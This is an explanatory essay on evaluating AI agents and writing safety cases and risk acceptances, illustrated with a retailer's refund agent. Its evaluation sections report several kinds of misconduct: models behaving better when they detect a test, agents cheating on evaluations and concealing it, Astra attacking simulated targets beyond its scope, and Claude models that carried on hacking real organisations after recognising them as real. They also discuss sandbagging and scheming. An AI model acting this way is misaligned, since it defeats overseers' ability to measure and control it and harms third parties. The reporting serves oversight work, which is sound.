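
Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to detect signs that it is being tested. If the model behaves better when it detects such signs, its test results will overstate how well it behaves in use.

The published results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, are hard to interpret partly for this reason. OpenAI based a test on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and Astra never did. Later that month, AISI published a test in which Astra did worse than Sol. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack,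 which plants harmful code in software that other people use, in 29.2% of runs. Sol did so in 6.3% of runs, and GPT-5.5 in none.

AISI ran this test in a simulation, so no live systems were at risk. It had also switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block such activity, so 29.2% is not an estimate for the product that customers use. When AISI rewrote the instructions to state that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on simulated internet targets. Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

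The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the tests gave Astra different ways to overstep. OpenAI planted an extra answer in the software that ran the test, while AISI looked for attacks on outside software. Astra may also have recognised OpenAI's test as a test. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questions the 0% partly for this reason. AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its own results, but it isn't clear how this would affect the 29.2%. Astra might have behaved better because it suspected a test, or attacked more freely because it thought the targets weren't real.

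It would help to know how often a model recognises that it is being tested, but nobody has a good way to measure this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found higher rates of evaluation awareness in GPT-6 Astra. In a passage quoted by the newsletter Transformer, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) counts cases in which a model reasons in writing about how it will be graded or monitored. That count is a minimum, since a model may recognise a test without writing about it. OpenAI also found that Astra has more control over its written reasoning than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. A newer model might therefore have a lower count only because it leaves more out of its written reasoning.

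The possible effect on a test is easy to calculate. Suppose the refund agent recognises a share *r* of the test requests and handles those perfectly, but leaks at a rate *p* on everything else. The test will then show a leak rate of

(1 − *r*) × *p*.

If *r* is 90%, an agent that leaks once in 10,000 real requests appears in tests to leak once in 100,000, which is the rate the retailer wants to claim. The vendor's 5,000 clean trials would provide only as much evidence as about 500.

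The retailer won't know *r*, but it can make the test harder to recognise by building it from old customer messages, with the names and order numbers changed. OpenAI did something similar when it simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour on them as Sol. Tests like these give better evidence than invented puzzles, though they don't remove the problem. Six days after publishing the system card, OpenAI expanded its stated limitations to say that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

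### Graders that miss the same mistakes

People can't read 54,000 transcripts closely, so testers often use another AI model as the grader. If the grader misreads the refund policy the same way the agent does, it will approve the agent's mistakes. Suppose the agent makes 20 wrong refunds in 2,000 test requests, and 12 of them come from a clause that both models misread. Even if the grader catches the other eight, the measured error rate will be 0.4% when the true rate is 1%. A larger test would only make the retailer more confident in the wrong figure. But if staff check a random 300 of the 1,992 decisions the grader passed, they have about an 86% chance of finding at least one of the 12.

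Anthropic tested for a related bias by checking whether its Claude models give better marks to transcripts when told that Claude wrote them. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the older Haiku 4.5 showed measurable favouritism, while Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 showed a bias of less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. This is reassuring about favouritism but doesn't rule out shared errors, because an impartial grader can still misread the clause.

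Graders can also check too little. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the agents had already got the correct answer to their task by cheating. They kept going because the public version of the test also checked whether an entrant had used the intended method. OpenAI's own version didn't check this, so it would have accepted their answers. An approver who saw only the score would have credited the model with skill it had not shown.

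AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model tested tried to cheat at least some of the time. An automated monitor searched the test runs for actions that broke the rules or went out of scope. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the number of models as five and the rate of attempted cheating for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. AISI checked its monitor against cases that people had identified by hand, and it treats the results as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some attempts. Its staff also review transcripts themselves for the capability results it publishes.

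Asking the agent to report its own mistakes is a poor substitute for this work, and a vendor that does nothing else has checked little. When AISI asked models about their own cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time, and they often had not mentioned it in their written reasoning.

### Tests that cause harm

Testing an agent can cause real harm because the agent is already acting during the test. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of those runs, a Claude model gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems, with three organisations affected in total. In the most serious incident, the model reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. In another, it published malicious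 software that ran on 15 real systems.

The instructions had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, because Anthropic and its outside evaluation partner had misunderstood each other about the set-up. Models can also wrongly conclude that they are being tested, and these mostly mistook the real systems for part of the exercise. Mythos 5 correctly suspected that it was on the real internet, then talked itself out of it, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. Opus 4.7 eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but carried on. A newer research model stopped when it realised this.

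Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. That seems reasonable for the open connection, but less so for the runs that continued after the model recognised a real target. Anthropic also sees a pattern consistent with newer models behaving better, but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison. AISI's results are another reason for caution, because Astra did worse than its predecessors.

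AISI ran one security challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of the runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work in realistic conditions. It intended them to attack only the simulated networks, but as OpenAI explains in its account of the incident, nobody had told them explicitly how they were allowed to use the internet. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, describes a later AISI test in which the models began with more access to internal systems than the researchers had intended, though this time they had no internet access.

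Harm from a test can also go unnoticed for a long time. Anthropic's earliest incidents happened in April, but it did not find them until late July. The two affected organisations it had managed to reach had not detected anything. In late May, one OpenAI team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI resumed the evaluations after some repairs, and the attack on Hugging Face followed within days. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that the company missed or failed to act on. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published an independent analysis, but Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only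 7 to 13 July. The public account of the earlier weeks therefore depends mostly on OpenAI. Both companies paused some of their work afterwards.

A test therefore needs its own authorisation, separate from approval to release the agent. If the retailer ran 5,000 test requests with the payment tool still connected to its bank, the agent could pay out up to £1 million. If a test meant to count disclosures used live customer records and a working email account, the agent could disclose real customers' data.

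The person who signs should have authority over everything the agent could reach during the test. The authorisation should state the configuration, which safeguards are off, which systems and data the agent may touch, and when permission ends. It should also name someone who will watch the runs live and can stop them. Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about scope would probably have prevented its incidents, but Astra sometimes exceeded its scope even after AISI clarified it. The retailer should therefore also block access technically, and confirm the block by attempting a payment from inside the test environment and checking that no money moves.

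### Checks an approver can ask for

Most of these checks require access to the agent or its test records, so the retailer should agree on them with the vendor before it buys.

| Ask for | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| The length of the test runs beside the length of real jobs, including the longest | Whether failures that appear late had any chance to appear |
| Results on cases with no permitted solution | Whether the agent hands over to staff or looks for a way round its limits |
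| Results on disguised real requests beside results on invented ones | A gap that may come from test recognition, or from invented cases being too easy |
| Staff marks for a random sample of results that the grader passed | Mistakes that the agent and the grader share |
| Complete records of some runs, including tool calls | Cheating, and near misses that the final reply does not show |
| A test of all the connected agents together, with their real permissions | Failures that arise when one agent relies on another |
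| Results with safeguards on and with safeguards off | How much depends on the safeguards, and what happens if they fail |
| The authorisation for the test and a log of anything that went wrong | Whether the test stayed within its limits, and whether anyone was watching |

For the refund agent, the retailer could sensibly start with staff marking and the comparison of lengths. It already has the old conversations and people who know the refund policy, and neither check requires the vendor to reveal how its model works. The comparison of disguised and invented requests is harder to interpret. A large gap would be a reason to distrust the invented tests, but finding no gap would be only weak reassurance, because the agent might have recognised both sets as tests.

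AISI found information from earlier incidents valuable for designing tests, and the retailer can likewise turn each past refund that staff got badly wrong, and each privacy complaint, into a test case. These tests will not uncover kinds of failure that nobody has seen before. AISI describes finding those as an urgent and open technical question, and OpenAI discovered its long-running model's failures only after staff had started using it.

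## Arguing from evidence: the safety case

By this stage the retailer may have the vendor's 5,000 clean trials, a count of wrong refunds, staff marks for a sample of conversations and a description of the software that limits what the refund agent can see. No single item is enough to decide whether the agent may go live. A safety case explains how the evidence as a whole is meant to support the conclusion that it may, so that another person can follow the reasoning and look for flaws.

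### Claims, evidence and doubts

A safety case starts with one claim about one system in a specific setting, because software that is safe in one place may be dangerous in another. A British defence standard of 2007, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) quote in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, calls for a case that holds "for a given application in a given operating environment". The safety case's author divides this claim into smaller ones that somebody could check, and attaches evidence to each.

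The author also has to explain why the evidence supports the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for AI developers in which the claim that a system poses no risk of a novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument connecting the two. For the refund agent, the argument would be that the vendor's 5,000 trials resemble what real customers send.

Engineers often draw the structure of a safety case as a diagram. In Goal Structuring Notation, a widely used format, claims appear above the reasoning that breaks them into smaller claims, and references to test results and other data appear at the bottom. A marker shows where a claim still has no support. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case in this notation.

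A defeater is a doubt that, if correct, would invalidate part of the argument. Some defeaters contradict a claim, as one disclosure would contradict the claim that the agent never discloses anything. Others only show that the evidence doesn't support the claim. If the grader can't recognise a disclosure, the agent may still be safe, but trials with no recorded disclosures are no longer evidence that it is.

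### A safety case for the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has now run 10,000 test requests built from old customer messages and found 100 wrong refunds. Its top claim might be that the approved configuration is acceptably safe to decide refund requests of up to £200 for the next six months. The retailer defines "acceptably safe" as wrong refunds in no more than 1.25% of requests and disclosures in no more than one in 100,000. The claim applies to the retailer's own website, where signed-in customers type their own messages and staff are available to take difficult cases.

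| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence should count | A doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong refunds stay within 1.25% | 100 in 10,000 trials, for an upper limit of about 1.2% | The requests came from real customers, and staff re-marked a sample | The agent and the grader misread the same clause of the policy |
| Disclosures stay within one in 100,000 | An inspection of the software that shows the agent one order at a time, failed attempts to get round it, and 5,000 clean trials | The agent can't reveal a record that it can't open | The agent opens the wrong person's order |
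| Staff can stop the agent before losses grow | A drill in which staff switched it off, and a cap on each day's payments | The drill used the real controls | Nobody notices that anything is wrong |

These sub-claims establish the top claim only if they cover every serious way the agent can do harm, and they omit wrongful refusals. The earlier sums could leave these out, but in a safety case the retailer has to either add a sub-claim about them or narrow the top claim so that it clearly excludes them.

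The case is weakest on disclosures. The 5,000 clean trials fall far short of supporting the claimed rate, so the case depends almost entirely on the software that restricts what the agent can see. Suppose a customer types in the order number from a neighbour's parcel. The software opens that order, as designed, and the agent tells the customer what was in the parcel and where it went. The earlier estimate that the controls were 90% likely to work does not cover this failure, because it happens even when the controls work as designed.

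If one request in 1,000 quotes somebody else's order, and the agent discloses information in one of every 50 such requests, there will be a disclosure every 25 days, which is twice the claimed rate. The vendor's trials did not test for this if every invented customer asked about their own order.

Writing the argument down has at least turned a vague worry into a small test. If the one-in-1,000 figure is right, the agent stays within the allowance as long as it discloses something it shouldn't in at most one in 100 of these requests. Supporting that limit would take 300 clean trials of this kind, whereas supporting the overall rate directly would take 300,000 ordinary trials. But the 300 trials cover only this route to a disclosure, and they would leave no room in the allowance for any other. It would be better to make the software check that the order belongs to the signed-in account, which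 would leave doubt only about people who share an account.

### As low as reasonably practicable

A system can meet its threshold even when an easy change would make it safer. British health and safety law addresses this by requiring employers to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. Engineers usually call this keeping a risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal held that an employer may leave out a precaution only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. An employer therefore has to take a precaution even if it costs somewhat more than it saves.

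The duty concerns people's health and safety, but the retailer can apply the same test. An agent that discloses data in exactly one request in 100,000 meets the threshold. Over a year it will make about seven disclosures, at a cost of £36,500. Suppose a filter on outgoing replies would halve that cost, saving £18,250 a year, but cost £30,000 a year to run. The retailer can ignore the filter under the fixed threshold, and the filter also fails an ordinary cost-benefit comparison. Under ALARP the retailer would probably have to buy it, because a cost of 1.6 times the benefit is hard to call grossly disproportionate. A £200,000 team to read the replies would cost 11 times the benefit, and the retailer could reasonably refuse. The law sets no exact multiple, so someone has to choose one and justify it.

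The result depends on whose losses are counted. The £5,000 is what a disclosure costs the retailer. A customer whose new address reaches a violent former partner loses far more, and a retailer that counts only its own losses will judge too many precautions disproportionate.

ALARP also can't replace the threshold. If every improvement were very expensive, ALARP alone would allow a large risk to continue. British regulators therefore also set an upper limit, above which cost normally doesn't justify leaving a risk in place. The Health and Safety Executive's 2001 guidance suggests a limit of a one in 1,000 yearly chance of death for workers, and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

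The ALARP test works when somebody can roughly estimate the harm, as the retailer can. Feakins and colleagues suggest that it could also help developers of the most advanced AI, whose risk assessments may include a tiny chance of a catastrophe so severe that the harm looks infinite. It is hard to see how, because if the harm is infinite, no precaution is disproportionate to it and the developer could never stop adding more.

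### Piper Alpha

Britain formally introduced safety cases in its nuclear industry in 1965, according to Feakins and colleagues. The North Sea oil industry began using them after the Piper Alpha platform exploded in July 1988, killing 167 people. Night-shift workers had started a pump without knowing that the day shift had removed its safety valve for maintenance. The platform's permit system was meant to prevent this but had failed.

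In 1990 Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended that the operator of each offshore installation submit a safety case to the regulator, showing that it had identified and controlled the major hazards. Regulations made this compulsory in 1992. Operators now had to make their own argument instead of showing that they had followed each rule on a detailed list. Cullen thought the safety case was primarily for the company, to satisfy itself that its operations were safe.

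Safety cases suit AI agents fairly well, since nobody can list everything an agent might do. The organisation that wants to release the agent has to say which hazards matter and why its controls are enough. Feakins and colleagues object to an AI proposal that would turn such arguments into fixed standards, because much of their value lies in their flexibility.

### Bias and paperwork

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson thinks that people who write safety cases are given the wrong task. Someone who has to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) puts this confirmation bias first in its list of the problems that Leveson (2011) identified in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*. The retailer's project manager, asked to show that the agent is safe, would cite 5,000 clean trials and an inspection report, but might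 soon try a neighbour's order number if asked to make the agent leak.

*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) cites research that found it "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to write a safety case free of this bias. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020), who defend the method, dismiss some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of development, but they accept that the risk of confirmation bias is credible.

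Another of Leveson's claims is weaker, though her argument about bias doesn't depend on it. Wilkinson, in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, picks out her "bold statement" that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates. Offshore drilling is dangerous with or without a safety case, and governments tend to require safety cases where the hazards are greatest. A higher accident rate in those industries is therefore weak evidence about whether safety cases help.

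The best-known failed safety case was for the RAF's Nimrod aircraft. On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led *The Nimrod Review* (2009), called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that missed the key dangers. According to his explanation, reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the people involved assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, so writing the case became a matter of filling in paperwork. A vendor who points out that other companies already use its agent without known trouble is inviting the retailer to make the same assumption.

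The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry* says Haddon-Cave's review cited the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident. In the passages that Aerossurance reproduces, however, Haddon-Cave criticises how badly this one was done. He concluded that a case drawn up with proper skill and care would have exposed the fire risks and prevented the loss. In a later speech to an oil industry conference, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary published as *"Piper 25" Oil & Gas UK Conference*, he traced the underlying causes to "a fundamental failure of Leadership, Culture and Priorities". The review is good evidence that an organisation can have a safety case and learn nothing from it, but it doesn't show that the organisation would have been better off without one.

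Haddon-Cave also wanted to rename safety cases "Risk Cases", presumably to stop authors from assuming the conclusion. According to a presentation by the Military Aviation Authority (2014), the regulator set up after his report, the government accepted 80 of his 84 recommendations but rejected the new name.

### Challenge, stated doubts and upkeep

Defenders of safety cases propose countering bias by having someone else try to show that the system is unsafe. The retailer could ask two people from its fraud team to spend a week trying to make the agent leak data or overpay. They would need access to the agent and its records, and they shouldn't report to the manager whose launch they might delay. Reviewers also need some knowledge of the work. Anyone who has answered the retailer's phones would probably think of the parcel label, which may never occur to an outside consultant.

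The author can also list unresolved doubts in the case, such as "Nobody has tested shared accounts." Such a statement is uncomfortable to show an approver, but it is more useful than another page of clean results. If the retailer later asks someone to sign for the remaining risk, that person can see from the list what they are accepting.

A safety case also has to change when the system does. Feakins and colleagues describe an established practice in which engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. They quote a 2008 term for neglected safety cases, "safety case shelf-ware". The refund agent's case would need revising after a new model version, a change to the refund policy, or a rise in the number of customers who use AI agents to claim refunds.

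The safety case would also need revising after some failures, and the structure of its argument shows which ones. Suppose staff find one disclosure in the first month, after 60,000 requests. An agent that leaks at exactly the permitted rate has a 45% chance of at least one disclosure in a month, so this one is very weak evidence against the claimed rate. But if the agent revealed an order from somebody else's account, which the retailer had added software to prevent, the disclosure disproves the claim that the agent can't open such orders, even though the monthly count looks normal. The retailer would then have little more than its 5,000 clean trials to support the safety case.

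### How AI safety cases depart from the older practice

Safety cases entered the debate about advanced AI in 2024, mainly through *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer and colleagues, 2024) and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024). Both papers cite the method's record in industries where failures kill people. AISI made safety cases a research topic the same year, and both Anthropic and Google DeepMind wrote them into their safety policies. *Safety cases for frontier AI* addresses the companies that build the most capable models. It explicitly excludes businesses that build products on those models, as a retailer with a refund agent does.

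Feakins and colleagues argue that AI researchers took the name and general idea of the safety case from other industries but left out much of the practice. Their main complaint is that the AI proposals mostly assess whether a model is safe to deploy only once it is finished, by testing it for dangerous abilities or behaviour. Aircraft engine makers run tests too, including simulated bird strikes, but an airliner is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design. Nobody would accept it merely because the test aircraft had not crashed. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* argues that if AI developers adopt none of the older techniques, the record of other industries gives them no reason to use safety cases.

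Clymer and colleagues concentrate on catastrophes that cause billions of dollars of damage or thousands of deaths. Feakins and colleagues also question which harms count, asking when a model that pursues a badly specified goal becomes a hazard under such a definition, and who decides. The refund agent could harm a great many customers, but nothing it could plausibly do would be a hazard under that definition.

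These criticisms are persuasive, but they don't show that anyone can write a good safety case for an advanced model. The paper's own example covers two hazards: a model that hides its real aims and a model that helps people build weapons of mass destruction. It makes claims about development, deployment and later monitoring, and supports each with published research. A developer would still have to replace that research with results from its own model. Feakins and colleagues concede that many of the numerical methods used for older systems may not work well for AI. They also note that none of the AI safety case documents they list has been formally peer reviewed, so it isn't surprising that the quality varies.

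The point about timing helps the retailer see where its own evidence can be strong. The retailer had no say in how the vendor trained the model, but it decides what data the agent can reach. If it makes that decision before building the agent, it can rule out some disclosures by design and has less to prove by testing.

### An outside review of Google DeepMind's case

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The conclusion follows from two premises. The first is that to cause severe harm this way, a model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and situational awareness, a working knowledge of its own circumstances. The second, based on test results, is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of the two.

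Barrett and colleagues (2026) describe their outside review of the case in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Six people each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, with little contact with the company. Following Leveson's suggestion, they tried to show that the system was not safe to deploy.

The reviewers studied DeepMind's safety framework and the model card but still could not tell whether the safety case had informed the decision to deploy Gemini 2.5 or was only a research exercise. The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers supplied their own definition, which included losses above $1 billion. The case covered "internal deployment" but did not specify whether that meant a few research teams or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. It also did not specify whether "the model" included the tools, memory and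 safeguards around it.

The reviewers then disputed the premise about stealth. DeepMind had argued that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled employees from doing severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need comparable skill. Barrett and colleagues found only a short paragraph supporting this and offered two counter-examples. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

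Knight Capital's loss is below the reviewers' threshold, and both events were accidents, whereas DeepMind's argument was about a model acting covertly. The CrowdStrike example still weakens the premise, because if one bad update can do that much harm by mistake, a model with access to the same channel might do it on purpose without being very good at concealment.

The evidence for the other premise was stronger, but only for a narrow claim. The reviewers thought the tests moderately supported the view that Gemini lacked top human-level stealth on DeepMind's chosen tasks, but only weakly supported the view that it lacked such stealth in real use. The tests could not rule out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly. The reviewers judged the evidence on situational awareness similarly.

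DeepMind itself had listed several defeaters but said that the case would still hold in the near future. It did not estimate the risks these defeaters left or explain why those risks were acceptable. The case also might not hold for long, because it relies on the model lacking situational awareness, which developers are trying to increase because it makes models more useful. The reviewers wanted DeepMind to specify what observation would invalidate the case.

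They also wrote three counter-cases, structured arguments against the original, which challenged its tests, its reliance on human oversight and its lack of any account of how DeepMind manages safety as an organisation. Clymer and colleagues had suggested a similar idea in 2024, called "risk cases". Feakins and colleagues are sceptical of risk cases, partly because the Ministry of Defence had rejected them. But according to the Military Aviation Authority's summary, the government refused a change of name, which is a weak reason to avoid a written counter-argument. In this review, the counter-cases combined scattered doubts into objections that DeepMind would have to answer.

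The review by Barrett and colleagues was harsh in one respect, because it held the case to the standard for a real deployment decision without knowing whether DeepMind had used it for one. But it also called the case unusually explicit about its structure and possible defeaters compared with most public justifications for releasing a model, and the reviewers could find its faults only because DeepMind had published it. A retailer can avoid the main ambiguity by writing the decision, its date and the decision-maker's name on the first page. If the case is dated later than the decision, it did not inform the decision.

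### OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026

OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* on 28 September 2026, after that summer's incidents with its agents. The company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards the results. For now OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", because each new level of AI capability adds complexity that makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

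The guidelines are about training, and The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that they don't cover the use of a model inside the company or its release to customers. Still, starting with training partly answers the complaint that AI safety cases begin too late.

Under the guidelines, as reported by the Chinese technology site IT之家 in *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the senior managers who lead a training run should answer for its safety case, and the company should take this into account in their performance reviews. Several senior people, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review the case, and each should be able to veto the run. Making the run's leaders responsible gives the work to people who know the system, but they are also the people who most want the run to go ahead, and the vetoes guard against this only if someone is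 willing to use them.

In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists written dissents and a complete account of residual risks among the guidelines' other headings. He thinks full adoption would greatly improve on current practice, but doubts that it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI. One of his worries is that a list of known risks can look complete and still miss the one that matters, which is also how the Nimrod safety case failed.

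By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced, and described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and then to customers. Calling these documents safety cases does not show that they meet the standard OpenAI had described as an aspiration seven weeks earlier, and an outsider would have to read one to find out.

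Fast release schedules make outside review harder. The DeepMind review took three months and covered one round of comments. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, but cancelled the plan over safety concerns. If reviewers start when a model is finished, its developer will often have replaced it by the time they report.

OpenAI has since given some outside reviewers earlier access. In November it signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models during training and internal use, "complementing our safety cases". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months, testing four claims. One is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' safeguards, and another is that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. These are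 close to the sub-claims of a safety case, and Apollo will try to disprove them.

Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from its reports, including evidence behind the conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns in conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

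## Writing and signing a risk acceptance

Even a careful safety case leaves doubts, and somebody has to decide whether to release the agent despite them. A signed risk acceptance records that decision but doesn't lower the risk. The retailer's operations director may refuse to sign until the refund agent's payment limit comes down. The release would then be safer, but only because of the lower limit, which the retailer could have set without a form.

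The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the US military standard usually known as MIL-STD-882E, makes risk acceptance the seventh of eight steps. By then, engineers should have identified the hazards, reduced the risks and checked that the reductions work. The standard also ranks the ways of reducing a risk, from designing the hazard out to relying on procedures and training, and signing for the risk is not one of them. The current revision is the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023).

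### Who signs

Under the military standard, the level of risk determines who signs. Assessors first put each hazard into one of four severity categories. A catastrophic mishap could kill someone or cost $10 million or more. Critical losses start at $1 million and marginal ones at $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. Each category also has criteria for injury and environmental damage. The assessors then judge how likely the mishap is and read the risk level from a matrix.

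| Likelihood | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

Slides from NDIA (2014), a US defence industry association, quote the purchasing rules that went with this matrix. The top acquisition official of a military service or agency signs for high risks, and an executive above the programme manager signs for serious ones. The programme manager, who has a deadline and a budget to protect, can sign only for medium and low risks.

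The matrix shows who decides, but not what they should decide. The standard defines an acceptable risk as one that the proper authority is willing to accept without further safeguards. Under this definition, even a high risk is acceptable if a sufficiently senior official agrees to it.

Who signs also depends on how far the assessor follows the consequences. The retailer prices a disclosure at £5,000, which is negligible on this scale, so the equivalent of a programme manager could sign for it however often it happened. But if a violent former partner could use a disclosed address to find and kill a customer, the mishap is catastrophic. The top official then signs if the assessor rates this as occasional, the middle rank if remote, and the manager if improbable, which generally means less than one in a million.

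Under NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), a single senior official issues a federal computer system's authorisation to operate. Butler and Douglas, in a guide for software teams that work for the government, describe this as a decision to let the system run and explicitly accept the risk. That includes the risk to other organisations, individuals and the nation as well as to the agency.

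In a draft of an earlier edition, NIST let organisations rearrange the other tasks but kept the official's acceptance as the last step before operation. An appendix to that draft covers the package of assessment results that the official reads, the continuous monitoring that follows approval, and the conditions for reauthorising a system.

An agency can also rely on a package that another organisation prepared for a system already in federal use. The 2018 edition, as quoted by the software company Rise8, calls this an authorisation to use. A retailer that relied on another retailer's records would be doing something similar, but it would need to see the records rather than accept an assurance that there were no problems.

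The Executive Office of the President's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as memorandum M-25-21, requires agencies to enable trained and accountable officials to accept the risks of AI "at the lowest appropriate level", partly so that they can act quickly.

A junior official usually knows the work better, but a senior one has less stake in a particular launch date. The retailer's refunds manager could reasonably sign for the risk of wrong refunds, because they come out of the department's budget. Someone more senior should sign for the risk of disclosing customers' information, because the manager would otherwise be risking their privacy to meet a departmental target.

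### When nobody has done the tests

The military matrix needs a probability, which may not exist for software. The standard calls the failure probability of a single software function "difficult at best" to determine and rules out basing it on historical data. Assessors instead combine the severity of the possible mishap with the amount of control the software has. The result determines how much analysis and testing they must do. If the software acts autonomously and could cause a catastrophic or critical mishap, they must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and test it in depth.

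If the team leaves any of that work unfinished, the standard requires it to record the software's contribution to the risk as high, so a team can't get a low rating for dangerous software by skipping the work. The programme manager must then document a choice between paying for the work and preparing a formal risk assessment for acceptance of a high risk. The default rating is lower for less critical software.

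This rule would count against AI agents, because nobody can read a language model the way an engineer reads code. An agent with autonomous control of dangerous equipment would probably start as a high risk, however well it did in tests.

The refund agent controls money and data, so the standard applies only by analogy. The £400,000 it could pay out in one bad day would count as a marginal loss. The retailer would have to analyse the agent's requirements and architecture and test it in depth, or record a medium risk.

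M-25-21 treats going without tests as a separate decision. It covers high-impact AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before deploying such a system, agencies must test it in a way that reflects real use. If they can't see the model or its code, they can query the service and look at the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results. They must also write an impact assessment, signed by the person accepting the risk.

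An agency needs a waiver, which is written permission to proceed, to skip one of these requirements. Only the agency's chief AI officer can grant one, and the officer can't delegate the task. The officer must find in writing that meeting the requirement would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must also report the waiver to the White House budget office within 30 days, certify each year that it is still valid, and revisit it if conditions change significantly. The agency must publish a summary, as far as law and policy allow.

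A fairly junior official can therefore accept the risk of a tested system, but skipping the test requires the chief AI officer's approval. This seems sensible, because an official under pressure to launch may find it easier to call a test unnecessary than to approve a system that has just failed one.

Pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must let people opt in and out where possible, and must still follow the practices where practicable. The memorandum sets no maximum size or length for a pilot, so an agency could run an untested system for some time without a waiver.

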